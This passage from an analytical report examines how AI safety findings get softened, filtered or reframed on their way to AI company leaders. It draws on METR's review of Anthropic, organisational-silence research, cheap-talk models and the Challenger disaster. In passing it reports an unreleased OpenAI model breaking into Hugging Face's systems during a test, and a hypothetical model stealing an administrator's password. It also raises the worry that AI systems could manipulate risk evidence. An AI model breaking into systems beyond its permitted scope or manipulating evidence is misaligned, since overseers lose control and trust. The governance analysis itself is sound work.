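| Claude Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant problems | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant problems | Uncertain |
| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant problems | Yes |
| The same would be true if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Yes |

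The second row matters most. METR accepted that the model couldn't fully automate research, but doubted that this alone made the risk low. AI progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction. Anthropic had also assumed that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, such as weapons development. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. Both gaps are in the argument itself, so better survey data would not have closed them.

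METR was also sceptical of asking staff how much AI helps them, because its randomised trials on software developers' productivity had led it to doubt that people judge such effects accurately. Anthropic's leaders would not have learned any of this from a summary that said "METR agrees with our conclusion".

METR prepared a second version of its review that dropped two criticisms, including the one about the misreported survey result, because it expected Anthropic to correct those passages.

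### What Anthropic disclosed in August 2026

In its next Risk Report, published on 14 August, Anthropic had to correct the previous one. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's biological weapons filters did not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. The February report had not treated these platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic now says the risk from its models in February was low, rather than very low as it had claimed.

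A director could have asked about this kind of fault. One internal setting switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations, so staff had no record to review. Anthropic later searched the conversations with a model, which marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62, plus a sample of 30 from the testing, and found no clear misuse. The company said the discovery made it more likely that it had other, similar problems it didn't know about.

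The Next Web describes a second failure, in which contractors used a stolen access key to reach models outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. The lapses Anthropic had published before were smaller. In 2024, for example, it reported finishing a round of evaluations three days late.

Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, meaning ones that act against their developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It repeated this rating when it released Claude Fable 5.1, and attributed it to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. It still thought its written arguments probably supported "very low", The Next Web reports. The higher rating is sensible, because a company that has just been surprised should allow for the possibility that its argument is wrong, even if it can't yet say which claim is false.

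The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had doubted the value of risk reports, but he changed his mind in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He found Anthropic's 186-page report moderately reassuring overall, provided the company was not leaving out the worst, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and had not expected the company to disclose them.

### Blind spots, redactions and the choice of reviewers

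Outside review of the February report did not catch the missing filters. METR had reviewed only the section on automated research, so it had no reason to ask about contractors. A reviewer of the biology sections might also have missed the problem if they had checked only the argument Anthropic gave them, which didn't mention the platforms. To find what an argument leaves out, a reviewer needs to look at how the company works as well as what it has written.

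Companies and their reviewers may also look for problems in the same places. Members of the US Congress noted in a follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by Rep. Casar's office, that the earliest of the company's incidents in cybersecurity tests happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The members argue that nothing suggests Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents. Anthropic says it has since introduced more thorough monitoring.

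Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos 5, review the draft of the August report, with access to internal messages and documents. In a 24-minute review, the model criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected to the complete redaction of an incident it rated as highly informative. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. They were useful, but a Claude model may share the faults of the Claude models it assesses. Anthropic recognises a version of this danger in its policy, which warns that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, analysts must consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

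Redactions limit what outside readers can check. For its November investigation, METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff, but the public version omits some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk. "We redacted a lot," wrote Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. That is a reasonable worry about publication, but it doesn't apply to Anthropic's directors, who should read the full version and ask METR which of the missing findings mattered most.

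The company also has a say in who reviews it. Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or whose success depends entirely on working with companies like it, and the Trust must approve the choice. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it also needs for its own research. A harsh review could put that access at risk. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the February report but didn't, and METR published serious criticisms. However, Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. A board that commissions a review can ask that its reviewers be allowed to do the same, and can have them send their findings to the directors before management has commented on them.

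## Why do staff soften bad findings before they reach the top?

Directors and outside reviewers can question only the findings that reach them. People often hold back bad news even when they didn't help cause it, and staff who report to a powerful boss have additional reasons to.

### Experiments on passing on bad news

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser recruited people for what they said was a comparison of deodorants. During the task, each participant heard that someone called Glenn Lester should call home immediately. Some heard that there was very good news for him, and others that the news was very bad. Then a man working with the experimenters came in, posing as Lester.

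*Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) reports that 35 of the 36 participants told Lester about the message. When the news was good, 82% also told him so, but only 26% did when it was bad, even after he asked if they knew anything else about the call. Most people with bad news gave him an accurate message without its most important part, much as the weak Larch memo left out the stolen passwords. The researchers named this reluctance the MUM effect. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* reports that both groups felt equally responsible for passing on the message and were confident they had understood it, so confusion doesn't explain the difference.

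In a 1972 follow-up, each participant sat in a waiting room with two people, one of whom was expecting a call with news. The call came while both were out of the room. When the other person came back alone, 85% of participants said that the call had come and whether the news was good or bad. When the person expecting the news came back, every participant passed on good news but only half passed on bad news. A chief executive whose launch is at stake is like the person expecting news, while colleagues on other teams are more like the other person. Those colleagues may therefore all know about a worrying test result before anyone tells the executive who has to act on it.

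Later researchers have found the effect in other settings. Dibble (2008), in *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News*, had 165 participants tell a friend or a stranger how they had done on a test, and people took longer to start when the score was low. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* (1979) describes experiments in which researchers "lost" postcards on public transport in five European cities. When the message was important, finders returned fewer of the cards with bad news, except in Madrid.

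Researchers disagree about why people are reluctant to give bad news. The Decision Lab describes an experiment in which Charles Bond and Evan Anderson had participants give someone a test result. They delayed bad results only when they thought they were visible to the recipient, which suggests that they wanted to look sympathetic. But *It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017) asked students to imagine knowing a close friend's exam result, and fear of upsetting the friend best predicted their reluctance to share it. Both motives probably exist, and they need different remedies. Anonymity can help a tester who worries about her reputation, but it does little for one who doesn't want to ruin a colleague's launch.

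Safety staff differ from most of these participants because reporting is their job. In Head and colleagues' own experiment, 35 students played middle managers who had to pass budget decisions on to their subordinates. They most often chose to deliver bad news face to face, although the researchers had expected them to use less personal means, such as a memo. The news went down the hierarchy rather than up, but the result suggests that people may not avoid delivering bad news when it is clearly their duty.

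### Silence at work

In 2000 the management researchers Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed that silence can spread through a whole organisation as employees come to believe that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. In their theory, employees form this belief partly from experience and partly from watching and talking to one another. If nobody speaks up, problems stay unsolved, which makes speaking up seem even more pointless. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29% of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged employees to express opinions openly.

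For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. At least once, 34 of them had felt unable to raise an issue they thought was important with their bosses because they feared the consequences.

| What employees feared or expected | Share of the 40 who mentioned it |
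|---|---|
| A bad reputation, for example as a "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Damage to a working relationship | 27.5% |
| That speaking up would change nothing | 25% |
| Punishment, such as losing a job or a promotion | 22.5% |
| Harm or embarrassment to someone else | 20% |

A chief executive who promises not to punish anyone for bad news addresses only one of these reasons. Twenty-six of the 34 also indicated that colleagues knew about the same issue and felt uncomfortable raising it. Some had learned to keep quiet by seeing what happened to others. For example, when OpenAI dismissed staff in 2026, their colleagues may have concluded that speaking up was risky, whatever the company's reasons.

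The study is better evidence of why people stay silent than of how often they do. The interviewees were part-time business students who volunteered for a study about speaking to their superiors, and the 34 include anyone who had stayed silent even once.

Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied the unspoken rules that keep employees silent. They interviewed more than 230 employees of a multinational technology company and found that people kept back ideas for improvement as well as bad news, Edmondson writes in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety*. They then developed survey measures for five beliefs, listed in a blog note, *Implicit voice theories* (2012): that a boss will take criticism of a project personally, that employees need solid data or a solution before they speak, that they shouldn't go over their boss's head, that they shouldn't embarrass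 the boss, and that speaking up will hurt their careers.

The belief that staff need solid data or a solution before they speak up is a particular problem in safety testing. A tester who has seen the model Larch steal an administrator's password in six runs has neither proof of danger nor a solution. If she waits for either, the company may release the model before she reports what she saw.

These findings have held up only partly. *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012), a study of four organisations, found that such beliefs helped explain who withheld information, even after accounting for personality and working conditions. But the beliefs did not predict what people would do in an imagined scenario, perhaps because the scenario measured willingness to help rather than to speak up. *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations* (Starbuck,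 2016) found most of the expected links when employees rated their own behaviour but few when their supervisors rated it, so some of the apparent effect may come from how people see themselves.

Fear may also be less important than the early research suggested. *The Bridge*, published by SIOP, a professional society of workplace psychologists, cites some evidence that apathy is a more common reason for silence. Employees who often speak up may still withhold a lot. When Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan combined earlier studies in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, the correlation between speaking up and staying silent was only −0.15, where −1 would make them exact opposites. A chief executive who hears from the safety team every day could still miss an important finding.

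### How pay can produce "yes men"

In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast showed how staff can have a reason to soften findings even if nobody is afraid and the boss wants the truth.

In his model, a manager has a rough impression of some fact and employs a subordinate to investigate it. The subordinate's finding will be more accurate if he works harder, so the manager wants to reward careful work. She can't check his finding against the truth, so she compares it with her own impression and pays him more when the two are close. This method is sensible as far as it goes, because her impression is partly accurate and careful work should usually come closer to it than careless work.

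But the subordinate has also picked up hints about what she thinks. His pay now depends on agreeing with her, so his best strategy is to report his best guess of her impression. Without any hints, that guess would be his own finding, and he would report honestly. With hints, he mixes the two. In a simplified form:

report = *w* × hint + (1 − *w*) × finding

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. It increases when the hint is more reliable and when his own finding is less reliable.

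Suppose a tester's work on Larch suggests a risk of 60 out of 100, but she thinks the chief executive would say 20. If she gives the chief executive's view a weight *w* of 0.5, she reports 40. If she has less time to test and trusts her finding less, *w* might rise to 0.7, and she would report 32. The chief executive sees a figure fairly close to their own and takes it as independent support, although much of it comes from their own opinion.

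Larger rewards encourage the subordinate to work harder, but they also give him more reason to conform. A flat salary removes both incentives. Prendergast concluded that companies face a trade-off between getting staff to gather information and getting them to report it honestly.

The model assumes that nobody can measure the truth in time to base pay on it, that the manager has her own impression of the truth, and that the subordinate can partly guess her impression. These assumptions often hold in AI safety work. The model also assumes the subordinate cares only about pay and effort, which is too cynical. Many safety staff chose the work because they worry about the risks, and their professional reputations depend on more than one boss's opinion. So the model explains why staff might feel pressure to report what the boss already believes, but it doesn't show how strong that pressure is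 in practice.

Executives can reduce this pressure by keeping their opinion to themselves until the team has reported, and by rewarding staff for accurate forecasts, since accuracy doesn't depend on the boss's opinion. Procedures, as well as conversations, can hint at the answer executives want. For example, Anthropic's follow-up with five employees in its survey could have suggested which answer the company preferred, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure.

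### Loss through layers

A small chance of losing a warning at each step adds up. Suppose four layers of staff stand between a tester and the chief executive, and each passes on a warning intact 80% of the time. The chance that it arrives intact is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. With two layers, it would be 64%.

The 80% is an invented figure, and the calculation assumes each layer decides independently. In practice, everyone in the chain may want the same launch to go ahead, so each layer may be inclined to stop the same warnings. If all four layers would always stop the same 20% of warnings, 80% would still reach the top, but the missing ones might be the most inconvenient. The calculation also counts each warning as either intact or lost, while real warnings often arrive weakened. It also leaves out people who restore missing caveats, as a good head of safety might after reading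 the original results.

A second reporting route helps if it is separate from the first. If a warning has a 41% chance of arriving by each of two independent routes, it has about a 65% chance of arriving by at least one. But staff may not use the second route. According to *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups*, which draws on 89 interviews, leaders two to five levels above an employee also affect whether that employee speaks up. A chief executive who reacts badly to one tester's warning may discourage employees they have never met from raising concerns.

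### Motives particular to safety staff

Safety staff expect to disagree with the same leaders many times, so they may save their influence for the most important disagreements. One man at a not-for-profit organisation told Milliken and colleagues, "We have to be careful about the battles we choose to fight." OpenAI's preference for "non-disruptive" recommendations may encourage them to hold back.

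Saving influence is sensible if it affects what a team asks for but not what it reports. Suppose the team thinks its chief executive will delay at most one launch in five. It may decide not to request a delay for Larch, but it can still write, "We put the risk at about 4% and would not delay the launch over it." If it changes the estimate to "low" to avoid an argument, the chief executive never sees the 4% figure. After several such reports, leaders may believe that the team had no concerns, when it was waiting for a better moment to raise them.

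Staff may also worry that colleagues will think them alarmist. Warnings about unlikely harms usually look wrong afterwards, even when the estimates were right, so an adviser who has already given several has reason to hesitate before giving another. In a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, wrote that some of them feared retaliation for raising concerns.

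Many employees at AI companies own shares or have a right to receive them, and a bad finding that delays a launch could reduce their value. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that when he left he had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it later released former employees from such agreements. The agreements restricted public criticism by people who had left, so they don't show that current staff softened internal reports. Shareholders also have a reason to want frank reports, because a disaster could destroy the company's value.

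Loyalty can have a similar effect to money. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for more advanced AI, wrote when he left in 2024 that it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working closely with its people every day. He had tried to be, but was sure some bias remained.

Lawyers sometimes give staff another reason to keep a concern vague or out of writing, because a court may later see what they wrote. In a 2024 competition case, a US judge criticised how far Google had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail, including training employees to copy lawyers into messages about sensitive contracts. In 2025, current and former Meta employees alleged to Congress that the company's lawyers had interfered with research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research. These cases show how legal caution can affect records, but neither involved tests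 of frontier models, so they do not show that it has affected reports on these models.

Lawyers can have good reasons to correct careless wording. A tester who writes "this model is illegal" has probably gone beyond her expertise, and "this model failed four of our ten safeguard tests" is safer and more useful. But if a lawyer asks her to report the four failures only by phone, the company has no written record to show its directors or the next team that tests the model.

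### How to tell a summary from suppression

Leaders can't read every concern, so someone has to decide which ones reach them. Suppose testers raise 100 concerns in a year, 5 of them serious, and each layer of staff passes on 80% of the serious ones and 20% of the others.

| Layers | Serious concerns that arrive | Other concerns that arrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 95 |
| Two | About 3 | About 4 |
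| Four | About 2 | Almost none |

Two layers would leave the chief executive with about seven concerns to read, which is manageable. Adding two more layers would remove about four minor concerns but also another serious one. So some filtering is useful, but a very short list can be a sign of too much filtering.

The Decision Lab describes a review by Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani that identified four ways messages change on their way up. Staff may pass on only some of what they receive, emphasise some parts and shorten others, withhold useful information, or actively change the content. The first two are part of any manager's job, but they become suppression when they have the same effect as withholding or changing a finding, even if the person meant well.

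Asking staff about their motives is less useful than comparing the summary with the original report. If a team lead cuts the number of practice computers from a report on Larch, the chief executive's decision is unlikely to change, but cutting the stolen passwords might change it. The person who ran the tests should see the summary before it goes to the chief executive and be able to attach a correction. The chief executive should be able to open the full report without asking the person who shortened it.

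The direction of the changes is informative too. Suppose a team lead makes eight independent changes to the tester's draft, and all eight make Larch sound safer. If each change were equally likely to make Larch sound safer or more dangerous, this would happen once in 256 times. The pattern doesn't prove that the lead was hiding anything, because the draft may have been too alarming. But the lead should be able to give a reason for each change, and the tester should be able to say whether she agrees.

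## Why do executives discount or reframe the findings they receive?

A chief executive may set aside even a frank and complete finding because the evidence is weak, or because the executive has reasons to want it to be weak.

### What a delay costs the person who orders it

Suppose that delaying the model Larch by ten days would cost its company $20 million and lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. On average, the delay would prevent $50 million of harm, so it would be worth the money. But there is only a 1 in 2,000 chance that it would prevent a disaster, so the chief executive would almost certainly lose $20 million and see no benefit. Most of the $100 billion in harm would also fall on people outside the company.

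OpenAI began requiring more monitoring after a harm became visible. In July 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company now requires monitoring during the reinforcement learning of its most capable models. This monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes and takes about 20% extra computing. Before the break-in, anyone who proposed it would have had to justify a large, certain increase in computing to prevent a harm that was still hypothetical.

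Competition makes waiting more damaging to a company. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies, which might be hard to agree on, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that month anyway. It later cited the competitive disadvantage of pausing as a reason for common safety standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It made such choices without knowing whether other companies had comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). So competition doesn't determine every decision. But OpenAI has an interest in saying that its pause put it at a disadvantage,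 because this supports its case for rules that would bind its rivals.

Executives usually also have a financial reason to favour a launch, because they often hold shares and investors like to back companies that keep releasing the best models. A board can pay executives in shares they can't sell for years, which gives them a reason to care about disasters that take time to appear. But a share price can't fall below zero, so holding shares doesn't make executives lose money in proportion to a very large harm.

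A written warning can also create legal trouble. In 1978 a California jury ordered Ford to pay $125 million in punitive damages over a fire in a Pinto car, after hearing that Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was weak. The judge cut the award to $3.5 million. An executive who remembers such cases may prefer not to have dangers put in writing, although courts can also punish leaders who chose not to find out.

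### Why discounting can be rational

Even an executive with none of these motives may have good reason to discount what a cautious safety team tells them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows something a decision-maker doesn't and wants a slightly different outcome. Economists call the adviser's messages "cheap talk" because the adviser gives up nothing by sending them and the listener can't check them.

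Suppose an AI model's true risk, *t*, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The safety team knows *t*. The chief executive doesn't, but wants to choose a level of caution, *a*, that matches it. The executive's loss is (*a* − *t*)², so large errors are much worse than small ones. The team wants slightly more caution, by an amount *b*, so its loss is (*a* − *t* − *b*)². Both sides know *b*. *Cheap Talk* (Sobel, 2007), a set of lecture notes by one of the inventors of this communication model, uses these losses as its leading example.

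Suppose *b* is 0.1 and the true risk is 0.5. The team wants caution of 0.6, so it would report 0.6 if the executive believed every number. The executive could subtract 0.1 from each report, but then the team would add 0.2, and so on, until exact numbers are no longer believable. Vaguer messages can still be believable, because a team that would exaggerate a little may not want to exaggerate a lot.

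Suppose the team says only "low" when the risk is below some cutoff *c* and "high" when it is above. After "low", the executive's best choice is the middle of that range, *c*/2. After "high", it is (1 + *c*)/2. For the team to be honest on both sides of the cutoff, it must be indifferent between the two responses when the risk is exactly *c*. The caution it wants at that point, *c* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between them:

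*c* + *b* = ½ × [*c*/2 + (1 + *c*)/2]

which gives

*c* = ½ − 2*b*

With *b* at 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. The executive responds to "low" with caution of 0.15 and to "high" with caution of 0.65. At a risk of 0.3, the team wants caution of 0.4, which is equally far from both. A third message would be believable only if *b* were below 1/12, or about 0.083, so the team can use at most two. When *b* reaches 0.25, the cutoff falls to zero. The team would then say "high" about every model, and the executive would ignore it and always choose 0.5.

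A cautious team's "low" is more informative than its "high," because "low" means a risk between 0 and 0.3, while "high" could mean anything from 0.3 to 1. An executive who complains that the safety team always sounds worried may be describing this problem accurately, since the team in the example rates about 70% of models "high."

Both sides lose from it. The executive's average loss is about 0.083 with no advice and 0.031 with the two messages. It would be only 0.01 if the executive let the team decide, because the team's choice is always wrong by 0.1 from the executive's point of view, while a response of 0.65 can be wrong by 0.35. The model leaves out the things real executives know that their safety teams don't, but it suggests that keeping a decision and then discounting the expert advice on it can be worse than delegating it. The team would also be better off if it could commit to reporting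 plainly.

The model doesn't show whether the team is too cautious or the chief executive is too eager to launch, because a bias of 0.1 in either produces the same equations. People may also be more honest than the model assumes. In a 2006 study by Hongbin Cai and Joseph Wang, volunteers played a version of this game for money, and the advisers revealed more than the theory predicted.

### What changes when the executive can check

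The problem largely disappears if the team has evidence that proves the exact risk and the executive knows the team has it. A team that found the highest possible risk would show its evidence. An executive who saw no evidence would then conclude that the risk was lower, so a team that found the next-highest risk would show its evidence too. The same reasoning applies at each lower level of risk, until the executive can conclude from silence that there is nothing to worry about. The economist Paul Milgrom described this kind of unravelling in 1981, using the example of a seller who knows how good a product is.

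The safety team could say "we are worried about Larch's hacking skills" whatever it had found, so the statement alone gives an executive little evidence. An engineer outside the team can check recordings of all 40 runs, including the six in which Larch stole an administrator's password. The team should hand over all 40, because an executive who saw only those six couldn't tell whether they were picked from a much larger number. The executive also needs to know which tests the team ran. Otherwise, if the report doesn't mention a risk, the executive can't tell whether the team found no problem or ran out of time to test for it.

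Some judgements will remain hard to check, such as whether nine days of elicitation was enough. The executive has to rely on the team's record for these, which is another reason to score the team's forecasts.

### The Challenger launch decision

On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight, there was evidence that people could have checked, but nobody had put it together. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. A presidential commission led by William Rogers traced the accident to a joint in one of the booster rockets. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint against hot gas, but cold made them stiff and slow to seal it.

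Morton Thiokol made the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. On the evening of 27 January, with freezing weather forecast in Florida, engineers and managers from Thiokol and NASA held a teleconference. Two Thiokol engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, explained why they feared the cold. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, then presented the company's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F. That was the temperature on the coldest earlier flight, when more hot gas had leaked past the seals than on any other. The engineers expected about 29°F the next morning.

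Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, said the data didn't support a temperature limit, since gas had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. He asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch. His colleague George Hardy said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against it.

Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about half an hour. Boisjoly and Thompson repeated their case until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his "management hat". Mason, Lund and two other managers then agreed to recommend a launch without asking the engineers to vote.

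Thiokol put its new position in a one-page fax. The company said that the O-rings would be 20 degrees colder than on any earlier flight and would take longer to seal, but it called the temperature data "not conclusive" and predicted that the booster would not differ significantly from the one on the coldest flight so far. It called these points an "engineering assessment", although the engineers opposed the launch. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the fax, so a manager in Utah signed it instead. The NASA officials who gave final approval for the launch never heard about the argument.

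Before a launch, contractors normally had to show that their equipment was ready to fly. Lund and Boisjoly told the commission that on the night before the Challenger launch, they had to prove that theirs would fail. They couldn't, because the shuttle had never flown at such low temperatures. When evidence is thin, the side that has to prove its case usually loses, so a chief executive who asks a safety team to "show me that it's dangerous" has in effect already decided to release in most close cases.

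The engineers could have made a stronger argument from the data they had. They discussed only the flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred in both cold and warm weather. The commission added the flights without damage. O-rings had shown heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest was about 1 in 300.

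The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. By the end of the programme in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

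Feynman also objected to how NASA described damage it had already seen. On one flight, hot gas had burned a third of the way through an O-ring, and officials called this a "safety factor of three" because the ring could have lost three times as much before failing. Feynman compared the burned ring to a new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. Engineers don't design beams to crack or O-rings to burn, so any damage meant the design had failed.

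### Did the managers know they were gambling?

The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, to "accommodate a major customer". It also found that Mulloy had placed a formal restriction on launches in July 1985 because of the O-rings, then waived it for every later flight. On this account, managers knew of the danger and took the risk because they cared more about the schedule and a large contract.

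The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected that account in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She found that both engineers and managers had studied the O-ring damage since 1981 and judged it an acceptable risk each time. Each decision became the standard for the next, until damage that nobody had planned for seemed ordinary. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She argued that on the night of the teleconference, NASA's managers were following their usual rules, which required numerical proof, and Thiokol was contradicting its earlier assurances that the joint was safe.

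Vaughan's account explains well how the danger lasted until 1986, but it is less convincing about the half-hour in Utah. By then Thiokol's engineers had stopped regarding the damage as normal, and Boisjoly had warned the company in writing six months earlier that it could cost lives. Their managers overruled them while an annoyed customer waited on the line. The managers probably didn't think they were risking seven lives to keep a contract. They may have sincerely persuaded themselves that the evidence was weak, which is easier when the customer wants that conclusion.

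The two accounts suggest different remedies. If everyone has got used to a danger, a company can ask people who did not approve the earlier exceptions to review them as if they were new. If executives are gambling deliberately, it can require one named person to accept the risk in writing and tell whoever oversees them. An AI company can't know in advance which problem it will have, so it should do both.

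### Common ways to reframe a finding

Executives rarely say that they are ignoring a result. They are more likely to restate it in a form that lets the launch go ahead, as the chief executive of Larch's company might:

| What the safety team found | How an executive might restate it |
|---|---|
| Larch failed in all 40 runs, after two days of elicitation | Larch can't take over a network |
| Larch has probably crossed the threshold | We are adding safeguards as a precaution |
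| Larch meets our definition of dangerous | The definition was too broad |
| Larch could help criminals | Larch adds little to what criminals already have |

Any of these restatements can be correct, so they are hard to challenge. Real companies have reframed findings in similar ways, some for better reasons than others.

One mistake is to treat a lack of evidence of danger as proof of safety. A company reassured by the 5% success rate in Meta's hacking tests would have been wrong, since other researchers raised the rate to 100%. OpenAI made a related mistake when it did not monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face.

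The word "precautionary" is harder to judge. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards as a precaution and said it had not determined whether the model required them. This was better than waiting for proof while people used the model with weaker safeguards. But a company that always acts "as a precaution" never has to announce that a model is dangerous, and its directors may not notice when a remote risk becomes likely. Directors can ask whether a confirmed finding would have required further measures, and when the company will settle the question, as OpenAI did within weeks for Astra.

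A company can also change the threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework because the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm. Under the earlier version, a model counted as Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI defended the change, saying that persuasion is hard to test before release and less clear-cut than a weapons risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that society also has to respond to persuasive AI, but didn't think this excused OpenAI from tracking it. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks lower priority just as their models came close to posing them.

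Anthropic has redefined its threshold for automated AI research several times. Until February 2026, according to GovAI, the next level was a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. Reaching it would have obliged Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. That month, as it was becoming difficult to rule out that its models had reached this level, Anthropic dropped it and kept only a higher one, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. In July it narrowed the remaining threshold, so that it no longer counts as crossed if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace stays constant or slows. The company says that it wants to detect runaway acceleration and that a steady pace gives little reason to expect it. The argument is coherent, but as with the revised biological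 weapons threshold, directors should ask whether the current models would have crossed the old one.

Sometimes a company decides that its rules don't apply to a model. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report because it did not consider GPT-4.1 a frontier model. That judgment may have been right, but executives who can decide which models the rules cover can avoid unwelcome results without having to dispute them.

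### Competitors and marginal risk

Replacing absolute risk with marginal risk is the most important of these reframings, because OpenAI and Anthropic have written versions of it into their rules. Marginal risk is the risk that one company's model adds to the risk other companies' models already pose. It makes sense to consider marginal risk, because if criminals can already get the same help from another model, keeping Larch off the market won't protect many people.

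This reasoning becomes a problem when every company uses it. Suppose three companies offer equally capable models without safeguards, and criminals with access to any of them have a 3% chance of causing a disaster. If one company withdraws its model, the chance is still 3%, so each can truthfully claim that its marginal risk is zero, even though the risk would disappear if all three withdrew.

Under OpenAI's framework, the company may lower the safeguards it requires if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's and share information to show this. These conditions are stricter than some news reports suggested. But OpenAI itself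 judges whether the risk increases meaningfully, and requiring stronger safeguards than those of a developer whose weak safeguards allowed the change may be a low standard.

The Safety Advisory Group also considers competitors at an earlier point, taking into account the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it assesses whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to announce this publicly. A director could ask the group whether it would have reached the same conclusion if OpenAI were the only company with such a model.

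Anthropic's rules have changed more. According to GovAI, the 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended this to any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic has instead started from a lower set of promises and committed to go further only in certain situations, which Anthropic sets out in an appendix:

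| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained |
| All competitors with such models can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

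The table leaves out the situation Anthropic is most worried about, in which a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that situation, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the table doesn't cover.

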